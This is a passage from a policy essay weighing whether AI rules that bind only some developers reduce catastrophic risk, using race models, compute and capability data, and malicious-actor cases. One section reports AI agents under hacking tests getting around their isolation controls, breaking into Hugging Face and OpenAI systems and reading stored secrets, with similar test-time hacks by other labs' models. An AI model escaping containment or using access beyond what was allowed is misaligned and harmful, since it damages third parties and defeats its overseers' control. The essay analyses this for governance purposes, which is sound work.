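To show more than this, critics need at least one of four stronger claims:

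- The developers least likely to comply are the most dangerous.
- Officials cannot find violators.
- Developers can move abroad, or are there already.
- Restraining the developers who comply gives the lead to those who do not.

Critics often make several of these claims at once. Kaushal and Nolan make the last three in two consecutive paragraphs. Separating them is useful because they lead to different conclusions. If regulation is insufficient, something needs to be added to it. If it is useless, it is a waste of effort, and if it is harmful, it should be stopped.

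If the least compliant developers are the most dangerous, a government would need more than regulation to deal with them. But it would have no reason to drop its rules for other developers unless those developers posed almost no danger. McGinnis comes close to assuming that they pose almost none when he says that the United States and other advanced industrial nations are likely to take more account of the dangers. However, a company can obey every law and still build a system with the wrong goals.

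A ban would prevent little if officials could find no violators, because it would restrain only people willing to obey without any threat of punishment. But officials do not need to find everyone. If they had a one in five chance each year of discovering a secret project that took three years, the project would have only about an even chance of finishing undiscovered (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Investors might well refuse to put hundreds of millions of dollars into it. A government or a fanatic might accept those odds, so even quite good detection would work better against some violators than others.

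A foreign company may operate openly, publishing its models and advertising for staff, and still be outside a national regulator's jurisdiction. Better inspectors would not help, but diplomacy or trade restrictions might. A national law is insufficient if the dangerous developers are already abroad, and it may be harmful if it causes companies to leave, since the government loses the oversight it had. Koonin contrasts AI companies with banks, which cannot easily escape their supervisors because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked supervision could move, spread its work over several countries or release its model to the public. Koonin may underestimate what such a company needs, since it would still have to buy chips and find customers.

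The claim about losing the lead is the most direct argument that regulation is harmful, and it is the hardest to establish. It requires that the rules slow compliant developers substantially, that a holdout is close enough to overtake them, and that the world is in more danger if the holdout gets there first. If a law delayed compliant companies by six months and the nearest holdout was three years behind, the law would not change who finished first. A disclosure rule might take only a few days of staff time, so this claim too is strongest against the strictest rules.

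The last of those conditions depends on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, it makes little difference who builds one first, and racing only brings the loss of control sooner. If careful developers can control it and careless ones will not bother, who builds it first matters a great deal. Kaushal and Nolan also assume that the first superhuman AI may dominate all later ones. If several would exist side by side instead, building one a few months later would matter less.

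Critics who agree that regulation cannot reach some developers may still disagree about how dangerous AI is. McGinnis thought the existential threat was exaggerated because developers could probably make AI friendly, which made an American lead attractive. Vinge thought superhuman machines might wipe out humanity and that neither physical barriers nor built-in rules would reliably restrain them, so on his view winning the race is much less reassuring.

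### What the critics would do instead

None of these writers recommends doing nothing. McGinnis wanted the government to fund research into safe AI, but he admitted that officials did not know enough to write clear requirements for it, or even to define the goal well enough to offer a prize. He therefore proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose the projects, as similar panels do for medical research grants in the United States. Each project would have to both advance AI and include safeguards. The budget would start small and grow if the work succeeded.

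Kaushal and Nolan also favoured enough public funding to make good teams want to meet the safety criteria. They hoped that shared technical standards would save responsible teams time in choosing a safe design. This is a clever answer to their own worry about speed, because safety would delay those teams less. They even considered a new Manhattan Project and suggested that an early breakthrough might be safer than a late one, since a hostile AI would have fewer advanced biological tools to misuse. They thought the Future of Life Institute was one of the organisations that could help choose who received the funding. Eight years later, the institute called for an industry-wide pause.

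The main argument that regulation is harmful doesn't apply to subsidies, because they let careful developers go faster. But subsidies reach only the developers who apply for them, so a malicious developer can ignore them as easily as a law.

Koonin wants the United States to stay at the frontier as a goal in itself. If someone is going to build very capable AI anyway, he would rather it were companies answerable to democratic institutions. Thierer also wants the United States to match the capabilities of its adversaries and of rogue groups. He would combine this with constant communication between countries and with "soft law" (informal rules and professional norms). Soft law is flexible and unlikely to slow anyone down much, but the objection that rules bind only those who obey them applies to it even more than to statutes, because following it is voluntary.

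Koonin would require domestic companies to keep detailed records of what their models can do, how they behaved when testers tried to make them misbehave, and what went wrong. A government body would read the records in confidence and could require changes before a problem became a crisis. This is a rule on development, and not an especially weak one. He objects mainly to licences and attempts at global control, but his warning that companies can leave would apply to his own proposal too. He also warns that documentation requirements can turn into "compliance theater", in which companies produce paperwork without making anyone safer.

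Koonin would pursue international agreements only on narrow subjects where the harm is severe and legitimate uses are few. He suggests lethal weapons without meaningful human control, AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His model is DNA order screening, where few legitimate customers want the genetic sequence of a dangerous pathogen and the companies that make DNA can check the orders they receive.

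The model fits AI less well than Koonin suggests. DNA companies can stop a suspicious order, but someone who trains an AI to design pathogens doesn't need to order DNA until they try to make a pathogen. Koonin himself says their training run would look like any other. An agreement could therefore police DNA orders more easily than AI training, though policing the orders might be enough to prevent an attack.

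He would also publicly fund interpretability research, the study of what a model has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Progress in this research could eventually make verification easier, so he does not regard his first constraint as permanent.

### Whether the alternatives do any better

Critics can hold regulation to Sotala and Yampolskiy's standard that nearly all AGIs must be safe or contained, but most of the critics' own proposals fail it too. If McGinnis's grants produced a safe AGI, someone else could still build an unsafe one the following year. If an American lead meant that Americans built AGI first, that would not stop others from building it later. Under Koonin's reporting rules, the American government would learn only about American companies.

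Defence is the best candidate for an exception. Koonin would protect essential infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, develop ways to detect and counter hostile AI, and secure the weights of the models on which the defenders rely. These measures do not require the consent of holdouts. A treaty may fail because one government refuses to sign, but a well-protected power grid can resist an attack from anywhere, including from a developer nobody knew about. The defender does not need to find the attacker first, have legal authority over him, or slow down anyone else.

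Such defences seem more likely to work against today's AI than against a superintelligence. Better-secured computers would make it harder for a swarm of agents to assemble a botnet. But Vinge imagined a mind that thought a million times faster than the people guarding it, so a year of its thinking would take about 32 seconds of their time. He argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up for long. The same gap in speed would handicap any defence that waited for human decisions.

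The defenders would therefore probably need very capable AI of their own. McGinnis hoped that a friendly AI with a head start in computing power could help find ways to prevent the dangers from other kinds. Sotala and Yampolskiy reached a related conclusion about proposals to absorb AGIs into ordinary society. Someone would have to keep the unsafe ones from gaining significant power, and neither humans nor narrow AI systems could do this indefinitely, so the plan would work only if people could first build AGIs that reliably shared human values.

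This makes defence depend on the leading developers being careful as well as fast. Their lead is worthless if they rush and build something unsafe, but moving too slowly may leave them facing a hostile system without adequate protection. Rules that made them more careful could strengthen the defence, as long as the rules did not make them lose the lead. A government can also secure its power grid while inspecting its AI companies, so the case for defence is not by itself a case against regulation.

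Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted much of the objection. They wrote that one uncooperative nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that limits in one country might encourage others to build AGI faster. They also worried that developers who saw the rules as a nuisance would follow the letter of the rules but not the spirit. They still generally supported regulation because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes, though they said they did not know which kind of regulation would work best.

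## Whether rules that bind only some developers reduce the total risk

Limits in one country may speed up work on AGI elsewhere, as Sotala and Yampolskiy feared, but they could still make the world safer overall if they make some developers much safer and others only slightly more dangerous. Simple arithmetic shows how much displacement would cancel the benefit.

### A simple model

Let C be the probability that covered developers cause a catastrophe, and H the probability that holdouts do. As long as both are small, the total risk is roughly C + H. A law cuts C by some fraction r, but displacement raises H by some fraction d. The total risk falls only if

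r × C > d × H

The left side is the risk the law removes, and the right side is the risk it adds.

Suppose a law halves the risk from covered developers (r = 0.5). If the risk from covered developers (C) is 4% and the risk from holdouts (H) is 2%, the law removes two percentage points and does net harm only if it more than doubles the risk from holdouts (d above 1). If C is 1% and H is 5%, the law removes half a point, and a 10% rise in the risk from holdouts (d = 0.1) cancels the gain. With d = 0.25, the law would lower the total risk from 6% to 4.5% in the first case and raise it from 6% to 6.75% in the second.

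These numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree about what a law would do to each group of developers and still disagree about whether to pass it, because they disagree about which group is more dangerous. They also show that a law isn't harmful just because there are holdouts. If the holdouts don't react to the law, d is zero and any reduction in C is a gain. The gain may be small, though. When H is 5%, even a law that made every covered developer perfectly safe would leave a 5% risk.

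The model treats the two risks as independent, which they probably are not. If AGI turns out to be hard to control, careful and careless developers are both more likely to fail. The model also leaves out the extra time a slowdown gives safety researchers. If researchers used the delay to find a way to control AGI, C would fall further, and H would fall too if some holdouts adopted it.

### How holdouts react

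Restraining some developers can make the rest more dangerous. Engineers who lose their jobs or lose patience with the rules may join a holdout and bring their knowledge with them. Investors may move their money for the same reasons. A whole company may move abroad, which transfers its share of the risk from C to H and perhaps increases it. Holdouts also gain time to catch up, and they may try harder once they think they can win. If covered developers buy fewer chips, holdouts may be able to get them more cheaply.

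*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post of short fictional scenes, imagines several of these effects together. After a hit film frightens the public, the United States shuts down its AI companies. Some of their researchers leave for India and Australia, which the United States cannot pressure because it needs them as allies against China. One to four years later, AI is as advanced as it was before the ban, but it is now being developed in countries that care less about safety. Nearly all the safety research done by Americans in the meantime proves useless because the systems they studied were too weak. The post offers its scenes more as illustrations than as predictions.

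Other effects work in the opposite direction. Holdouts learn from the leaders by reading published research, stealing model weights, and training their own models on the answers of better ones, which is called distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, since they would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A slowdown might also reassure a holdout that is racing mainly because it fears losing. If these effects are stronger than displacement, d is negative and the law reduces both risks.

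The argument about copying has a limit. Suppose an American company stops for two years and its nearest rival is one year behind. The rival can spend the first year learning from work the company has already done, and by the time it runs out of things to copy, the company has lost its lead. Security rules avoid this problem because guarding model weights better makes theft harder without slowing the company's own research very much.

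Climate policy has a similar difficulty. When one country taxes carbon, some production moves elsewhere, and economists call the resulting rise in foreign emissions carbon leakage. They measure it as a share of the domestic reduction, so a rate of 25% means that a quarter of the benefit is lost. The equivalent for AI is dH divided by rC. With d = 0.25, the rate is 25% in the first invented case and 250% in the second. Most estimates of carbon leakage are well below 100%, so national climate policies usually still reduce global emissions.

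The same may not be true of AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so leakage can exceed 100% only if foreign factories are dirtier or expand a great deal. An AGI project could become far more dangerous by moving to a developer who takes fewer precautions. Climate damage also accumulates over billions of tonnes, while a single malevolent AGI might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

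Nobody has measured d for AI, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of one of its causes, lost lead time. The post assumes that America has ten times China's computing power and equates this to a lead of one to two years. It then considers bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test their models for dangerous abilities. Such tests might cost a company $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train a future model. According to AI company employees cited in the post, delays and complexity would bring the real cost closer to 1% of training. If later laws added another 1%, America's advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times, which by the same conversion would shorten its lead by three to six days.

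The estimate applies only to mild laws. Each 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes could use up a twelfth to a quarter of the lead unless rivals slowed down too, and a ban could use up all of it.

### What the formal models find

Researchers have also studied the race with mathematical models. Since nobody has data on how AGI races end, the models can only show what follows from their assumptions.

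*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. All the teams have the same level of "enmity", which runs from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

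More teams and more enmity usually make the outcome worse. Suppose capability can be anything from 0 to 1, enmity is at its maximum, and nobody knows how capable any team is. Two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and enmity of only 0.5, both choose complete safety.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be safer the further ahead it is. At maximum enmity, its safety level equals its lead, so a team that leads by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose a higher level, the other team could win by taking enough risks.

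Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator in their model, but adding one shows that a moderate law binding only some developers could be worse than either no law or a strict one. Suppose there are two teams and the law binds only the leader, which is ahead by 0.4. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 90%. If the law requires complete safety, the other team still wins, but it only needs to cut its own safety to just under 0.6, so the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. If the law bound both teams to complete safety, there would be no disaster.

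That result depends on the holdout being able to catch up by taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so a leader ahead by more than 1 can be completely safe and still win. A real holdout that lacks chips might be unable to catch up this way, because skipping safety tests would not give it more chips.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation would improve social welfare. Their developers either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Those who ignore them work faster by a factor s, but have a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers tend to imitate whoever is doing best. If the race is short and the final prize is large, there are three possible situations:

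- If p is below 1 − 1/s, everyone is better off working fast, and regulation does harm by preventing this.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), everyone would be better off being careful, but the careless developers win and others copy them. Regulation is useful here.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), the danger is great enough that developers choose to be careful anyway.

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps when the chance of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. With more than two teams, the upper limit rises, so regulation helps more often. In some modelled long races, where developers earn more from ordinary products along the way than from the final prize, people are too cautious and closer monitoring lowers welfare.

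In Han and colleagues' model, developers can accept a one-in-three chance of disaster in return for working 1.5 times as fast, so the model is clearly not about extinction. Developers who suffer a disaster lose their winnings, and in one version their competitors share the loss, but the rest of humanity loses nothing. The model therefore gives a good reason not to overregulate ordinary AI products, but its "innovation zone" is a poor guide to whether governments should restrain work on AGI.

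In newer models, all firms share the loss from a catastrophe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. More firms mean more speed and more risk, and if there are enough of them, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the research, explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. In this model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, so displacement is negative. But when there are only a few firms, limiting their resources, for example by restricting their computing power, can increase the danger because it also leaves them fewer resources for safety.

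*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to calculating the value of partial coverage. In its calculation, three American companies each use half of their computing power for research to make their models more capable. They advance from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited this research to the level best for the companies as a group, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

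If only one company follows the rule, the chance of catastrophe is 57%, and the reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Its two rivals also slow down, cutting the share of their computing power that goes to this research from 50% to 35%. If they hadn't, the chance would have been about 61%. In the simple model, d is about −0.12.

Rivals do not always react this way. In Gan's model, if the prize for winning is less than three times what each company would be worth without it, a little restraint by one of the three companies makes the other two speed up. Slowing down can also be harmful if safety research makes no progress during the extra months, because the world then spends longer exposed to dangerous models. And because Gan's model includes no foreign companies, it cannot show what would happen if American firms took 69 months and Chinese firms did not.

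Two other papers disagree about whether greater danger makes developers more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and slow down or speed up at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Both risk a disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. They race if the risk is low, and the leader waits for safety to catch up if the risk is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, so a temporary rule might do lasting good by getting both firms used to waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the risk does not affect the decision to race. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, whereas firms in the first model earn profits throughout, even when they are behind. The winner-takes-all assumption better fits a government that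 expects a superintelligence to give its owner control of the world, because that government would have little reason to accept coming second.

The models also give different results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Teams in Armstrong's model choose how careful to be just once, so they cannot respond if someone cheats. Real companies can respond, which favours disclosure rules for the developers that regulation reaches. But those developers may become less willing to wait if they suspect that a holdout is working in secret.

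### Weak rules and badly designed ones

A mild law removes little risk, but it may prepare the way for a stronger one. Mandatory tests and protection for whistleblowers could reveal alarming behaviour while there is still time to act, and an agency that already knew who owned the largest data centres could enforce a stricter law sooner. Astral Codex Ten adds that governments tend to overreact after a disaster, so mild rules that prevented a small AI accident might also prevent much harsher rules. But a mild law could also make politicians think they had dealt with the problem, and it's hard to tell which effect would be larger.

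A weak rule can also reduce safety if it binds the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a weak rule requires only the second company to meet a safety standard, the first can cut its spending on safety, and the finished product may be less safe than with no rule.

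Companies may undo part of a rule's benefit by changing something the rule doesn't cover. Gan considers a requirement that every company use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The companies respond by moving the rest of their computing power from customers to research on more capable models, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also limited the speed of research, the chance would fall to 4%. This suggests that the White House accord, which calls for audits but doesn't limit the speed of research, would leave most of the danger in place even if every signatory kept its promises.

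The scenes in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* show how even strong rules could go wrong. In one, a safety researcher wants to investigate a new model's worrying abilities, but her manager orders her to fix its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos instead, because the regulator will not approve the model otherwise. In another, a regulator approves large computing requests from defence contractors and well-known AI companies but rejects a harmless experiment on how AI models work. In a third, a licensing law drives out open-weight models and leaves three companies making more than half of everything manufactured in the United States.

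In the first two of these stories, the main effect is to lower r, because the law directs effort to the wrong things. The third is more serious because it describes a danger that C and H do not measure. People could avoid extinction and still lose control of their future to a few companies. Supporters of licensing might answer that fewer competitors would make the race safer, as most of the models predict, but that is reassuring only if someone can hold the remaining companies to account.

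In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel complains that many proposals don't explain exactly what problem they would solve or how. He thinks such hasty rules could also put the United States at a disadvantage in the race to develop AI. His complaint is a good reason to ask both supporters and opponents of a law what they expect r and d to be.

### Applying the same test to staying ahead

Koonin and other critics would rather keep the United States at the frontier, but that policy could also fail to lower the total risk. Racing may raise C because companies have less time to be careful, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces H by more than it raises C.

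Suppose that racing raises C by half. If C is 4% and H is 2%, racing adds two percentage points, so staying ahead would break even only if it eliminated the risk from holdouts. If C is 1% and H is 5%, racing adds half a point, and staying ahead needs to cut the holdouts' risk by more than 10% to reduce the total. Staying ahead therefore makes most sense when H is large relative to C, which is also when partial regulation is least useful.

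A holdout can still finish after the leader does, so being first reduces H only if the leader uses its advantage to prevent the holdout from finishing, deter it from using what it builds, or defend everyone else against it.

Anthropic, which wants democracies to lead in AI, argues that the countries where the most capable systems are built first will shape the rules and norms for it. Those rules and norms may influence companies that want to trade with those countries, but they are unlikely to influence a developer who means harm.

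*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a more forceful approach, in which the US government runs a national project to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide. The government would have to meet six conditions: stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology away from terrorists, avoid a war, keep control of its own systems, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. If it had an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition, it would have only about a 26% chance of meeting them all (0.8⁶).

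Barnett and Scher expect the project to keep misuse low, because few people would have access to the most powerful systems, but they rate the risks of war and loss of control as high. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt, so a supporter of the project would probably give it better odds. The supporter would still need to explain how the project would meet each condition.

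A lead also gives the leader time to be careful. AI Futures Project gives an example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI takes over. In that example, if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance might fall to about 40% while America stayed ahead of China. Gan gets a similar result, 47%, for a common rule that delays the companies by no more than 12 months. The agreement is weak evidence, because Gan took the 75% figure from AI Futures Project and used the 40% figure to set how quickly safety research reduces danger.

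In both examples the lead lowers C instead of H, and regulation makes the companies use that lead. Without a rule, each American company may be afraid to slow down because of its American competitors, even if China is far behind. But the same rule becomes much more dangerous once the companies have used up the lead. AI Futures Project would therefore relax the limit if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

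Restricting chip exports is more likely to reduce the total risk than racing is, because it slows foreign developers that the rules don't bind without making American companies less careful. Astral Codex Ten reports a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed companies to sell China advanced chips. The mild safety laws discussed in the same blog post would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8 times. Protecting America's lead is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose chip sales than to oppose those laws.

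## Which developers are most likely to build a dangerous system

The value of a law that binds only some developers depends largely on whether those developers are the most likely to cause a disaster, or whether a foreign army or a doomsday cult is more likely to. A developer can cause a disaster only if it can build or obtain a dangerous system and then either fails to control it or wants it to do harm. American companies, Chinese companies, governments and small malicious groups differ greatly in ability, care and intent.

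### Who has the ability

American companies make the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its figures from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, and leading models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152. Companies in both countries have released stronger models since.

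The American companies also have far more computing power. Researchers measure it in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, and the five leading American developers about 6.1 million in total. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

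At the end of 2025, China as a whole had AI chips equivalent to about 2 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about a third of these, or 660,000 H100-equivalents, in breach of American export rules, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow them to do.

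According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their capacity from companies like these. A government that wanted to limit large training runs in America could therefore start with the few companies that own most of the chips.

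China is unlikely to close the gap in chips soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese manufacturer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. China's six leading AI firms also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

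Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open models lag are also rough estimates of how far China lags. In May, Epoch estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. But the average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. The lag looks about twice as long by that measure.

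Other tests also suggest that four months is too short. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai had rated its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private so that no developer could train on the answers. *How far behind are open models* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests, and argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

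The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag only in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that open models trailed the leading ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also warned that open models might not quickly match two American models from April 2026, which had made unusually large advances. Later evidence supports the warning. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's next model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

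All these estimates are much shorter than the lead of one to two years that Astral Codex Ten inferred from computing power. If the lag is four to six months, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes would use up between a third and three-quarters of it. But because Chinese companies have so few chips, they might find it much harder to move ahead than to stay close behind.

Governments own little of the computing hardware needed to build a dangerous system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The leading supercomputer cost $7 billion. The data might not include secret military computers, but the United States or China could more easily take over a company than build a rival to it. A state programme that began with such a takeover might have the country's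 best models from its first day.

A small group could not afford to train a frontier model. Epoch roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an H100 GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, that training run would cost about $700 million. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored nearly as well but took only 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would cost about $6 million under the same assumptions.

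A rich criminal or a cult could find $6 million. But that sum pays only for the final training run, and developers usually use more computing power on experiments than on the run itself. The group would also need people who knew how to do the work, and it would end up with a model no better than one it could have downloaded for free.

### How careful the leading companies are

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research institute that OpenAI asked to review the incident, found that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents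 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security.

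Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never sold. A law that covered only products would not have applied to it, which supports the view that governments need rules on development as well as use. But OpenAI already had strong reasons to keep its agents contained and had built controls to do so. A legal duty to isolate dangerous models during tests would have helped only if it had led to better controls or to outside checks on them.

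Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release.

These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but they count against the claim that the dangerous developers are the ones regulators cannot find. The companies responsible are among the best known in the industry. They have offices, executives and records, and a court can order them to explain what happened. They also failed to keep a capable system contained, the task that would matter most with a superintelligence.

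Critics can reply that people know about these failures because the companies admitted them. Suppose one company has three accidents and reports them all, while a secretive rival has ten and outsiders discover only one. The first company will look three times as dangerous as its rival. If Chinese companies or military laboratories have had similar accidents, they may not have disclosed them.

This is a good reason not to rank developers by their known accidents. But it doesn't make the American companies any safer, and a lack of reports from a Chinese company isn't evidence that it had an accident. A company whose models are worse at hacking should have fewer accidents of this kind even if it takes less care. In the British and American tests, for example, Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on about half of them.

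Even the companies that disclose accidents may not disclose everything. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Yet Axios reports that on 19 July the agents identified another weakness, in a machine underlying their test environment. A law could let investigators choose which dates they examine.

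It is fairer to compare developers by their published safety practices, because these don't depend on who has had an accident. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any test results for its hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking by outsiders. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help develop an attack when the request did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

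A company's country does not reliably show how careful it is about safety. The Chinese company Z.ai was one of 16 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023 and may grade harshly, graded eight companies on safety. None scored above a C+, and Meta and Z.ai both received grades in the D range.

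The Chinese companies therefore seem less careful on average, at least about misuse, but the American companies' models are more dangerous. It is hard to say which matters more. No comparable evidence exists about military programmes. Secrecy would hide their mistakes from outside experts, and a general who feared that an enemy was ahead would have much the same reason to hurry as a chief executive worried about a competitor.

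### Who would want to cause harm

Almost everyone who could build an AGI today wants to survive it. Companies want customers, and governments want a population to govern. *Unethical Research* (2016), by Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy, is the main attempt to think through the exceptions. They noted that computer security experts routinely publish methods of attack so that others can prepare defences, but that nobody had done the same for malevolent AI. They then listed who might want to build one, including armies, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly, criminals and doomsday cults.

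Pistono and Yampolskiy thought such a project would be more likely to succeed if no oversight board existed and the developers kept their code secret. The first condition supports regulation. The second is less convincing now than in 2016, when it was reasonable to hope that outsiders would spot a harmful purpose by reading the code. Much of what a modern model does depends on its weights, and nobody can read its goals from those. Publishing the weights also gives the model to everyone on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list. The list shows that motives exist, but the paper doesn't estimate how many people would act on them.

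In April 2023 an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, a program that ran on OpenAI's models, to destroy humanity. The program searched the internet for powerful weapons, posted some threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. This is the best-known attempt to use AI to destroy humanity, though it was closer to a prank. If the user was serious, they chose the method that would probably occur to most malicious people, which was telling a respectable company's model to do harm.

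Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and a great deal of money, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had hoped to kill far more, but its gas was impure and its biological weapons had failed. A capable AI model could supply the skill the cult lacked. Such groups are rare, with only one in several decades, but each would be more dangerous with expert help.

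States have many hostile aims, but these fall far short of human extinction. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Although they apparently had a superpower's backing, the hackers chose an American company's product, and Anthropic could see what they were doing and closed their accounts.

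A government could also build an AGI as a weapon. It would presumably want the system to harm only its enemies, so if the system threatened everyone, the most likely cause would be a mistake, as it would be with a company's system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to do well in their test, according to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, noted that every destructive command the intruder sent to the company's cloud systems was a simulation, but this did not make Hugging Face's data any safer.

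### Why a malicious group would adapt someone else's model

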